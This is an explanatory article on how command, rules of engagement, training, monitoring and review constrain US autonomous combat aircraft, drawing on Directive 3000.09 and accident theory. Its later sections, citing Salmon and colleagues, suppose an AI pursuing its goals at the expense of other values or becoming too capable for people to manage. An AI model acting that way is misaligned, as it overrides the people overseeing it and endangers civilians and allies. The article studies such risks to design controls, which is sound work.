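# Sociotechnical controls for autonomous combat aircraft: how command, procedure, training and human oversight can contain AI risks

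## The aircraft, the people around it and the layers of control

An autonomous combat aircraft is an uncrewed aircraft built for combat whose software decides how to fly and carry out a task without continuous remote piloting. By contrast, the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, steers it from the ground over a data link, and a cruise missile follows a route that planners loaded before launch. An autonomous combat aircraft receives a task, such as patrolling an area, and its software works out the turns, heights and speeds. The agent is the software that makes these choices, and a simpler autopilot beneath it carries them out. The operator is the person who gives the aircraft its tasks and supervises it, either from the cockpit of a nearby fighter or from the ground.

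Much can go wrong with an autonomous combat aircraft even when no part breaks. The AI agent may find a solution that nobody foresaw or wanted. The operator may trust it too much or be too busy to monitor it. Engineers guard against some of these problems with code, such as a separate monitor that takes over near a safety limit. The other safeguards, called sociotechnical controls, consist of people, procedures and organisations. They include a chain of command, rules on the use of force, manuals, training, a person watching a display and a plan for when the data link drops. Air forces are still working out many of these controls for aircraft they have already ordered.

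### The aircraft in December 2026

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme covers uncrewed jets that work with crewed fighters. On 17 June 2026 the service ordered its first two designs into production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril (the prototypes are the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A). The price is classified, but officials put it at no more than about a third of an F-35's, or roughly $30 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

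The planned number of collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) has grown fast. In June the U.S. Air Force planned to have more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run (*Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). By mid-September the goal was at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). The Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, named the two jets Vengeance and Fury on the same day (Stassis, 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*). A third American design was flying by early October, according to *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026).

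None of these aircraft is in operational service. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, puts their entry into service around the end of the decade, with F-22 pilots as the first airborne controllers, followed by F-35 and F-47 pilots. It is still unclear how many CCAs one pilot will manage, and past proposals have ranged from three to eight.

The Air Force buys the agent separately from the airframe. Six companies may compete to supply it, three of them hold funded contracts, and the service plans to choose one main supplier for the first aircraft by summer 2027. A government-owned software standard lets one company's agent run in another company's jet. In *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026), Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the purchase, distinguishes "flight autonomy", the safety-critical software that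 keeps the aircraft flying, from "mission autonomy", the software that carries out tactics and tasks. Suppliers can rewrite or replace the mission software without changing the flight software. The unit that experiments with the aircraft would like to fly it, send in criticisms and corrections, and have an improved version the next day. This makes it harder to write manuals and training courses, because the agent that operators must learn to predict may change overnight or come from a different company next year.

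Other countries are building comparable machines. Boeing's Australian arm worked with the Royal Australian Air Force to develop the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, a jet that teams with crewed aircraft. The Turkish company Baykar makes the Kızılelma, a jet-powered uncrewed fighter. In 2025, Britain's Royal Air Force introduced StormShroud, a much smaller propeller-driven drone that jams enemy radar to protect crewed jets.

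### One mission, from tasking to debrief

Exercises in 2026, together with long-standing practice for crewed aircraft, give a fair idea of how a CCA mission would run.

Control starts well above the operator, with planning in which the operator has little part and the agent has none. A joint force commander sets the aims of a campaign, and an air component commander turns them into missions with the help of staff in an air operations centre. *C2 of Air and Space Power* (2014) describes the centre as the place from which the air component commander directs and supervises the air forces and keeps track of friendly and enemy activity. The staff's main product is the air tasking order, which tells each unit what to fly. The Lightning Press' *Joint Air Operations Planning* describes a repeating cycle that runs from the joint commander's guidance to the start of the order's execution.

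At the unit, operators turn the order into a plan that the agent can use. Airmen of the Experimental Operations Unit uploaded mission plans from a ruggedised laptop when they flew a YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base in April 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. Such a plan can set the area the aircraft must stay inside, the heights it flies at and what it does if the link fails. Operators therefore exercise much of their control over the flight before engine start. The unit's commander is responsible for the plan, but responsibility for the risk sits with more senior people. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who leads the unit, said that it was learning at a "risk tolerance accepted by the USAF's most senior leaders".

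The operator used the same laptop to start the taxi and take-off. Software steered the jet along the ground and into the air while the operator watched and could send it new orders. Airmen did the checks, obtained the clearances and loaded the weapons. Anduril says a handful of maintainers with a few days' training were enough to keep the aircraft running.

Once airborne, the CCA takes direction from a fighter pilot. The Air Force tried this in October 2026, when an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A what Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, calls high-level directives, which the software interpreted and executed. In an earlier trial with a stand-in drone, the directives included flying to waypoints, holding a combat air patrol and running through an engagement with an airborne threat, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Pairs F-22 Fighter with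 MQ-20 Combat Drone*. The pilot assigns the task, usually on a touchscreen tablet, and the agent determines how to carry it out.

An agent that chooses how to carry out its orders has more freedom than it may seem. Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, gives an example in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026). An aircraft is patrolling a set area when one corner becomes unavailable. A human pilot adjusts the route slightly without much thought. An agent may stop following the boundary and cut across the corner to cover more ground. Its orders allow this, but nobody else in the sky expects it. A mission commander, who ranks above the pilot in the chain of command, coordinates the whole formation. Airspace controllers assign each flight a block of altitude, and everyone in the neighbouring blocks depends on the agent staying in its own.

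Under present policy, a person makes the decision to shoot, even when software flies the aircraft. According to Search, an agent could one day control the aircraft from engine start to the return to base, except for selecting targets and using weapons. The U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". The same announcement quotes a general who welcomed proof that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible because a person authorises the launch and the software carries out the steps of firing. Rules of engagement from higher command determine whether the pilot may authorise it alone or must ask. Neither statement indicates how many seconds the pilot will have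 to decide, or how much of the pilot's information will come from the aircraft rather than from what the pilot has seen directly.

The announcement also describes the operator as in command of the aircraft "at all times", but this is possible only while the link works, and an enemy will try to jam it. Search notes that an older uncrewed aircraft follows a fixed set of pre-approved actions when it loses contact, so its crew knows in advance what it will do. An agent could instead be allowed to keep choosing its own actions. In either case, the operator can do nothing until contact returns, and whoever approved the lost-link instructions has in effect made the decisions for that part of the flight.

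After landing, the operators download the data and run their checks. In Cantwell's account of the panel, Jensen said that engineers' usual analysis would be inadequate for a working squadron, and that pilots need a debrief in "pilot language" covering what the agent did and why. His unit is developing tools for this with outside partners. More senior people then decide whether to change the tactics, send the software back to its maker, or stop flying the type for a while.

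### Commands go down, feedback comes up

Very little of that account is about the agent's code, which researchers who study accidents would consider normal. They use the term "sociotechnical system" for people, machines and organisations that produce a result together. The Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), by the law professor Mitt Regan, applies the idea to weapons. Regan argues that a debate confined to fully autonomous weapons misses risks that arise wherever AI enters the process of using force, including when a person makes the final decision.

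In engineering, the idea of layered control goes back to the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen. Rasmussen's 1997 paper, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, describes a hierarchy that runs from government through regulators, companies and managers down to the staff and the dangerous work itself. Each level limits what the one below may do through laws, policies, plans and instructions. Information about what is really happening has to travel back up, or the upper levels make decisions without it. Rasmussen added that pressure to save money and effort pushes everyday work towards the edge of what is safe, often by small steps that each look sensible to the people taking them.

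Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made this into a general theory of accidents, most fully in the 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the system fails to enforce some limit on its own behaviour, which can happen even when every component works as designed. A controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a model of the thing it controls. If feedback is late, missing or wrong, the model becomes inaccurate, and a command that would be safe if the model were correct can be dangerous.

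Regan's example is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. The ship's equipment showed the airliner's altitude correctly but not how fast it was changing, so the crew had to work that out in their heads during a gunfight. A systems engineer had suggested displaying the rate of change years before, but the designers left it out. Attributing the crew's mistake to human error is accurate but does little to help prevent another one.

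Leveson also draws two parallel hierarchies, one for the people who develop a system and one for the people who operate it. The connection between them is unusually important for CCA. Commanders, squadrons and operators form the operating hierarchy. The acquisition office, the software companies and their engineers form the development hierarchy, which can change the agent between sorties. Unless operators are told about a change, their understanding of the agent may no longer be correct. Operators also give feedback to developers, and the Air Force's contracts tie part of a supplier's earnings to that feedback.

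A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026, and General Atomics' test flights stopped for about six weeks before resuming in May with a software fix. This is how a feedback loop should work under the theory, but it happened in a peacetime test programme, with a wreck to examine and no enemy to exploit the pause. Rasmussen's warning about pressure also applies, since the programme's leaders advertise its speed and the June contracts came four months early. Trevithick reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition official, tells his staff that "speed kills, wear a seatbelt", which suggests he is alert to the danger.

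### Six layers

A layer is one safeguard in a series, each meant to stop harm that the others let through. Six layers cover most of what people and organisations do to keep an autonomous combat aircraft within set limits.

| Layer | What it consists of | Example in a CCA mission |
|---|---|---|
| Command and authority | The chain that settles who may give which orders, and who answers for the result | A unit commander approves the mission plan |
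| Rules of engagement | Orders stating when, where and against whom people may use force, and who may authorise it | A pilot checks a target against the orders before authorising a shot |
| Operator training | What operators know of the agent's abilities and failings, and their practice in stepping in | Airmen rehearse with the agent in simulators, then fly sorties |
| Monitoring | People and instruments that watch the aircraft and the agent during the flight | A pilot notices on a tablet that a CCA is leaving its area |
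| Fallback | Actions laid down in advance for when something fails | The aircraft flies a set route home after losing its link |
| Independent review | Scrutiny by people outside the unit that flies the aircraft and the company that makes it | Outside testers judge whether the aircraft is ready for service |

The layers of control overlap. A pilot who countermands a bad turn draws on training, monitoring and authority at once, so a single jammed link or exhausted pilot can remove several layers together.

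Testers' independence is also a matter of degree. When the Experimental Operations Unit took CCAs to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, members of the Air Force's operational test centre observed. The U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force tests collaborative combat aircraft at Creech AFB*, presents this as a new, faster procedure in which testers gather data from exercises run by the operators, to inform fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process". The testers benefit from seeing ordinary users operate the aircraft early. However, they give up some control over the conditions the aircraft faces, and they still belong to the service that wants 500 CCAs.

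### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military AI describe human involvement with three phrases, which Human Rights Watch used in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take a given step until a person orders or approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts without a person able to intervene. People use these terms loosely. For example, in the Air & Space Forces Association panel *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, a speaker applied "human on the loop" to work with VISTA, a modified F-16 that carries software agents and pilots together.

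The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe particular functions better than whole aircraft, because one collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) sortie can involve all three. The pilot is in the loop for releasing a missile, on the loop while the agent flies its patrol, and out of the loop when the link is lost.

Schemes that grade machines by their autonomy also give little indication of how well the human contributes. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) points out that a person assigned to approve a computer's conclusions may supervise in appearance only. It attributes part of the problem to the "loop" itself, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American fighter pilot John Boyd described. The schemes focus on deciding and acting, it argues, while familiar failures, such as losing track of the situation, occur in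 orienting. A pilot who presses the release button counts as in the loop even with a poor understanding of the situation. Cropsey's concern that pilots may be overwhelmed by data is also about orienting.

Manheim and Homewood propose a different division, between control and oversight. Control is the power to act on the system to prevent failure, by setting limits beforehand or stepping in while it runs. Oversight means monitoring, judging and correcting the work, often after the event, or setting policy from above. An operator who redirects a CCA exercises control, while an investigator who reads the flight data a week later exercises oversight, which can prevent future accidents. Oversight that aims to prevent harm depends on control, because an alarm is useless if nobody can act on it. Both need somebody who understands the system well enough to recognise a failure, which is hard when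 the agent's good decisions and its mistakes can look alike from the cockpit.

Several kinds of evidence help show whether the layers of control work, each covering a different aspect. Written rules establish who formally has authority. Hazard analyses identify possible failures before they happen, but seldom show how often they would occur. Experiments with operators measure what people notice and miss in tasks simpler than war. Flight tests use real aircraft under protected conditions. Pilots and planners know where practice differs from procedure, but few of them have yet worked with these agents. Accident inquiries examine real harm, mostly from older machines. A safety case has to combine all this evidence into an argument that a particular aircraft is safe enough for a particular use.

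## Written rules: who may authorise what

The written rules set out who may approve an autonomous weapon for service and who may waive that approval, and these people work far from the cockpit. A written rule is evidence that someone with authority decided on a control, but not that squadrons follow it or that a pilot with a few seconds to decide could follow it.

The main American text is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive issued in January 2023 to replace a 2012 version. It binds the whole department, from the officials who buy weapons to the commanders who use them, but not the rest of the government. Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the CIA is among the bodies it does not cover. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then in charge of the policy, told reporters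 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires of an armed jet

The directive covers a jet built to carry missiles but not one that carries only sensors. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting in which a weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The rule does not require a person to approve each shot. Because it covers commanders as well as operators, a commander who approves a plan before take-off may supply much of the required judgement.

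Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 one official told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop", and neither did the 2012 version, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes.

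The directive's clause on time and place applies most directly to a patrolling aircraft. A weapon must complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive specifies no durations or distances, so whoever writes the mission plan sets the actual limits.

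A jet that loses its link while chasing an approved target may carry on inside its area and time window. If it cannot finish within its limits, it must end the engagement, because it cannot ask the operator for further input. The 2023 text has no separate rule for lost link, and lists degraded communications and jamming only as possible causes of failure. The 2012 version required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not, after losing contact, attack targets that no operator had already selected. The current glossary definition of a semi-autonomous weapon implies much the same, so the practical difference may be small, but engineers now have to infer the lost-link rule for an armed jet from that definition.

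Other clauses require the display to show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, report the system's status, and provide a clear way to switch functions on and off. The services must also certify that operators have trained on what the system can do. The flying manuals that would turn these requirements into cockpit procedure for the CCA are still in draft.

The directive also covers software changes, which is a pressing issue for an aircraft whose agent may change overnight. Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, any later change requires further testing, using automated tools where feasible, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, testers must also show that programmers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. Nightly updates help programmers make corrections quickly but make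 the retesting requirement harder to meet.

The senior review is the highest level of authorisation. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Before development they check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, keeps to limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding they look for demonstrated results, including tests against realistic enemy action, adequate training, a final legal review and a system for noticing when conditions of use have changed.

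An approved weapon must go back through the review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. Putting a new supplier's agent in an old airframe may or may not count as a substantial change. "Fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so the Experimental Operations Unit can fly its jets for years without triggering the approval required before fielding.

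Many weapons do not need the senior review, because a semi-autonomous weapon system is exempt if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. The CCA appears to qualify, since the Air Force says a person authorises every weapon release. Pentagon purchasing rules must require officials to document any such exemption, and that record should exist before formal development and again before fielding.

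Some fully autonomous weapons are also exempt, provided an operator supervises them and can step in. One exemption covers the defence of crewed platforms against sudden or overwhelming attack, and another covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles on operations. A CCA that selected and shot down missiles aimed at an F-22, or at another CCA, could plausibly qualify. Both exemptions apply only to "materiel" targets, which normally means equipment. An incoming missile clearly counts, but it is unclear from the text whether a crewed enemy fighter does.

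In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The rest of the directive stays in force, including its requirements for human judgement and testing. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. A war over Taiwan or the Baltic would presumably count as urgent, so the review could be waived in the kind of war for which the Air Force is buying the aircraft.

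The public can learn very little about how the review process works in practice and has no means of checking the projects it lets through. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still found the department "largely unforthcoming". According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders mistook the 2012 review process for a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons. That misreading may have stopped projects the process was never meant to block.

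### "By doctrine and policy alone"

Whether a jet needs senior approval depends on whether it is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets" without further help from an operator. A semi-autonomous one "is intended to only engage" targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The first definition is based on capability and the second on intent, so a jet whose software could choose and attack a target, but whose users always make that choice themselves, arguably fits both.

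Just Security notes that some weapons in service can already act autonomously and are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Its example is the Altius drone made by Anduril, which also builds the FQ-44. Anduril markets the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. The drone could be used either way, depending on the operating procedure.

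This reliance on procedure is older than AI, and air forces have decades of experience with it. Under the directive, "fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous, although a modern radar-guided missile finds its target with its own seeker in the last part of its flight. They qualify because crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in front of the seeker when it switches on. But a missile seeker searches a small patch of sky for a few seconds, while a CCA could search a large area for hours, so the same kind of procedure has to prevent many more mistakes.

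A procedure is also quick to change. Commanders need new approval to use a weapon outside its exempt category, so a squadron that let its jets choose their own targets would be breaking the rules. But the aircraft itself may not prevent this, and a unit that keeps losing jets because jamming blocks its operators' approvals has a strong reason to ask for fewer approvals. Engineers can make the rule harder to break by locking the weapon until it receives a coded approval from the operator. Changing the weapon's category would then require changing the software, which leaves a record and should lead to new tests.

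### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and ordered yearly reviews afterwards. Searches in early December found no reissued directive, so the January 2023 text is still the one to use. It is not known how the update will change it.

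The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and blames earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI. It also calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Another provision would deny companies the ability to disable or materially modify, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that troops depend on. That would limit how freely a CCA supplier could release a new agent between sorties. An official who regarded the senior review as an unnecessary barrier could cite the memorandum in support of cutting it, although no passage orders the Pentagon to weaken the rule on human judgement.

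A week later the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego argued that weaker safeguards would raise the risk of friendly fire and civilian harm, and that a single incident could lead an ally to withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an incident by deceiving a weapon fielded too soon. Gallego questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also asked the department six questions, including whether it had assessed this kind of manipulation and whether it had briefed allies, and requested answers by 26 June. NOTUS reported the week after the letter that none had come.

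The point about deliberate deception is the most specific to aircraft. A CCA flying from an allied base may share the sky with the host's airliners and fighters, and an enemy who learned how its sensors identify hostile jets could try to make a friendly jet look like one. The existing directive requires testing against "adaptive adversaries", and such testing is slow. Gallego's letter is a warning and contains no evidence that the Pentagon planned to drop the requirement.

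Supporters of faster revision point to how quickly the technology changes. The Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date six months after it is written. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, welcome the fixed cycle and argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that picks targets and directs the force as well as the drone or missile. That would matter for a CCA whose pilot approves targets from a list that other software has compiled. They also warn against waiting, because Russia is learning from autonomous weapons it already uses in Ukraine. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, was not very worried about the revision, reasoning that the military wants weapons that work.

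These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Rounds, Bondar and Mande argue for revising the rules often, and frequent revision could make them stricter. Gallego objects to relaxing them hastily. A yearly review could serve both sides if it drew on test results and reports of failures.

Congress has considered requiring some of that information by law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill, finished in committee on 10 June, that would put the human-judgement rule and the review process into statute. It would also require a way for operators to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and a central store of failure and near-miss reports. The Pentagon's operational test office would judge whether the weapons work as expected, but the administration's budget request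 would cut its funding by two-thirds. In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to include such safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new four-star headquarters for uncrewed weapons to be working in an initial form by 1 October 2027. Its planners seek "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those the Army or Air Force has over its own people and equipment. The existing directive makes the services responsible for design, testing and training, and combatant commanders responsible for using the weapons as approved. A command that did both would bring feedback from users closer to the people who buy the weapons, but would leave fewer outsiders to object.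 The new command's role in the CCA programme, if any, is not yet clear.

### Rules of engagement as limits a machine can use

The directive determines which weapons the force may have, while rules of engagement govern their use on a given day. These rules contain many words such as "hostile" and "threatening", and a computer can apply only the parts that someone has turned into measurable quantities.

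Air defence crews have long worked under a simple version of such rules. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight" they may fire at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. This single setting determines whether a crew may fire at an unidentified aircraft, but software for an autonomous jet needs finer settings.

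In an invented example, an F-22 pilot leads two armed CCAs that are protecting a tanker. The orders allow the CCAs to attack enemy fighters that threaten the tanker, inside a set area, after positive identification and with the pilot's approval. Planners might translate these orders as follows.

| Part of the order | Limit in the software | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | A box 80 nautical miles by 40, between 15,000 and 45,000 feet | Whether the box still makes sense if the tanker moves |
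| Target class | Fighters only | Whether this fighter is a threat |
| Identification | Radar return matches an enemy type, no friendly reply to a coded radio query, and a track that began over enemy territory | Whether these signs could all be wrong together |
| Authorisation | The pilot approves one named group of aircraft | Whether an attack is lawful and wise now |
| Expiry | Approval ends after 60 seconds, or at once if the sensors lose the target | Whether events have overtaken the approval sooner |

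Four aircraft now head for the tanker at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. Their radar returns match a fighter the enemy flies, but opposing air forces sometimes fly the same type, as Russia and Ukraine do with the Su-27. None of the four answers the coded query, though a friendly jet with a broken transponder wouldn't either. The pilot checks with the airspace controllers, who have no friendly flight listed there, and approves the group.

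Under Directive 3000.09, a "particular flight of enemy aircraft" is a specific target group, so with that approval the CCA is still acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive expressly excludes a type of aircraft from the term. If the pilot had approved every fighter of that type inside the box, the software would have been choosing the individual targets.

Then the four fighters split up. Two keep coming and two turn away, but the pair that turned are still inside the box and on the approved list, so every limit in the software permits an attack on them. The original order, however, covered fighters that threaten the tanker, and it takes judgement to tell whether the pair are going home or circling round to approach again. Just Security raises a similar problem on the ground, where a drone swarm is sent against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear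 whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

Finally, suppose that jamming cuts the link 30 seconds after the approval. The planner set a 60-second limit on approvals, so the CCA may still fire for another 30 seconds. Over a full minute, each target could travel eight miles, enough to mix with other traffic. When the approval expires, the CCA cannot request another, so it must break off, even if that exposes the tanker. A longer limit would protect the tanker better but raise the chance of hitting the wrong aircraft. Software can enforce either limit, but commanders should choose between them deliberately, before the flight.

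### Judgement, control and involvement

Critics of autonomous weapons usually prefer another standard, "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. It has no agreed definition either. A person can exercise judgement beforehand, by deciding where and against whom to send a weapon, whereas control suggests a continuing power to affect what the weapon does.

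The American government defended its choice in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, arguing that an operator might control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement if they press a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. This is a fair criticism of approval steps that are only a formality. It works less well as a defence of approval given far in advance, because even careful judgement loses its value as the situation changes.

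In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful control. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a live data link. A jet that breaks off when its target stops being a threat could satisfy both conditions after losing its link. A jet under constant supervision could still fail if its operator did not understand the agent. Many campaigners also want a person to be able to intervene. A CCA allowed to fire after losing contact would not meet that requirement, although the American directive could allow it.

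Jovana Davidovic, another philosopher, argues in *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI* (2023) that people who demand human control often don't say what it is for. Safety, accountability and respect for human dignity are different purposes that call for different arrangements. On an autonomous jet, a person assigned to catch errors needs time, a way to stop the shot and a source of information other than the agent. The person who answers for the result needs authority and a sound grasp of the system, and may be hundreds of miles away. The F-22 pilot already has the tablet, so it is convenient to give the pilot both jobs, but the pilot may be too busy to catch errors and too junior to answer for the design.

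British policy spreads human involvement across a weapon's whole life. *Human Machine Touchpoints*, a paper Britain submitted to the UN talks in 2018, identified many points of human control, from design and testing to the planning of an attack. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be live supervision or limits set beforehand. Separate British rules cover the assurance of AI. The approach draws attention to decisions that are overlooked when human control is thought of only as a pilot pulling a trigger, such as the choice of a 60-second limit. Its weakness is that everyone involved can assume that somebody at another stage did the important checking.

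International rules have not settled who may authorise what. The UN called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, and a group of government experts has been discussing draft text. According to Just Security, they had not agreed on a treaty as of July 2026, partly because they still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Software cannot stand trial, so legal responsibility has to rest with a person or a state. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI with "the human operator and the chain of command". The directive likewise requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

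Individual guilt is hard to establish when nobody intended the result. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and lawyers dispute when recklessness is enough. A commander who sent a CCA into an airline corridor knowing that its agent confused airliners with bombers might be guilty, but one who relied on honest test reports that turned out to be wrong probably would not be. The doctrine of command responsibility also covers superiors who knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an agent cannot commit one. In the case of the scattered tanks, Just Security finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target could be held responsible.

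The state is easier to hold responsible than an individual, since it answers for what its armed forces do whether or not anyone is personally guilty. But the only consequence may be compensation. The United States eventually paid the families of those killed by the USS Vincennes, without accepting legal liability, and prosecuted nobody.

Investigators of an autonomous jet's actions would need to recover the version of the agent, the limits loaded before take-off, what the pilot's display showed and the time of the approval. The Senate draft would require the military to keep records of target-selection data and logic. The 2023 directive requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit, but it does not specify what an aircraft must record or for how long.

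## Imagining failure in advance: the study of a combat aircraft run by general AI

People can write rules only against failures they have thought of. Autonomous combat aircraft have almost no service record to learn from, so rule-writers have to predict how the aircraft and the people around them might fail. In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) and looked for ways it could cause harm. AGI means AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can, including tasks its makers never planned for. Such an aircraft is far beyond anything now flying. Most of the eight researchers specialise in human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

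The 2024 study grew out of a shorter one, *It’s risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022). The earlier study concluded that the most critical risks would come from an AI that pursued its goals at the expense of other things the system should protect, or that became too capable for people to manage, rather than from one that performed badly. The 2024 study added a second method, sorted the risks into five categories and called for new safeguards, including "broader sociotechnical system controls".

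The agents that fly today's CCAs are much narrower than the general AI imagined in the study, but several of the risks still apply to them because those risks do not depend on general intelligence. A simple program can pursue a badly chosen goal, and a squadron can forget how to do a job after handing it to such a program.

### Breaking the nodes

The method used in both versions starts with work domain analysis, which describes a system by what it is for and what it has to work with. Analysts draw a chart with five levels, called an abstraction hierarchy. *Pathways to Failure?*, an earlier study of railway level crossings by Salmon, Lenne and colleagues, describes the levels. The top level holds the system's purposes. The second holds the values and priorities by which people judge whether the system is serving those purposes, and the third holds the general functions it has to perform.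 The fourth holds what the equipment can physically do, and the fifth holds the equipment itself.

Lines join the items, or nodes, on neighbouring levels. Reading upwards from a node shows why the system needs it, and reading downwards shows how the system achieves it. To find possible accidents, analysts suppose that a node has failed and follow the lines. At a level crossing, for example, keeping cars and trains apart depends on alerting drivers to a train, which depends on visible and audible warnings, which depend on lights and bells. In 2007 a truck driver near Kerang, in Australia, drove towards a crossing, apparently unaware that a train was coming, and 11 passengers died in the collision. On the chart, that accident is a failure of the function "alert to presence of train". The chart does not include drivers, so analysts cannot end their explanation by blaming the driver.

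In the broken-nodes version, WDA-BN, analysts go through such a chart and work out what would happen if each node failed. The small chart below is an invented example for a jet that protects a tanker aircraft.

| Level | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect the tanker |
| Values and priorities | No attacks on friendly or civil aircraft; few losses |
| General functions | Identify approaching aircraft; attack when a person authorises it |
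| Physical functions | Send a coded radio query and read the reply; measure position and speed |
| Objects | Query radio, radar, data link, missiles |

If the query radio fails, the jet can no longer read replies and must rely on radar alone to identify other aircraft, which makes it more likely to attack a friendly one. An engineer could find this failure without the chart by listing the parts and considering how each might break.

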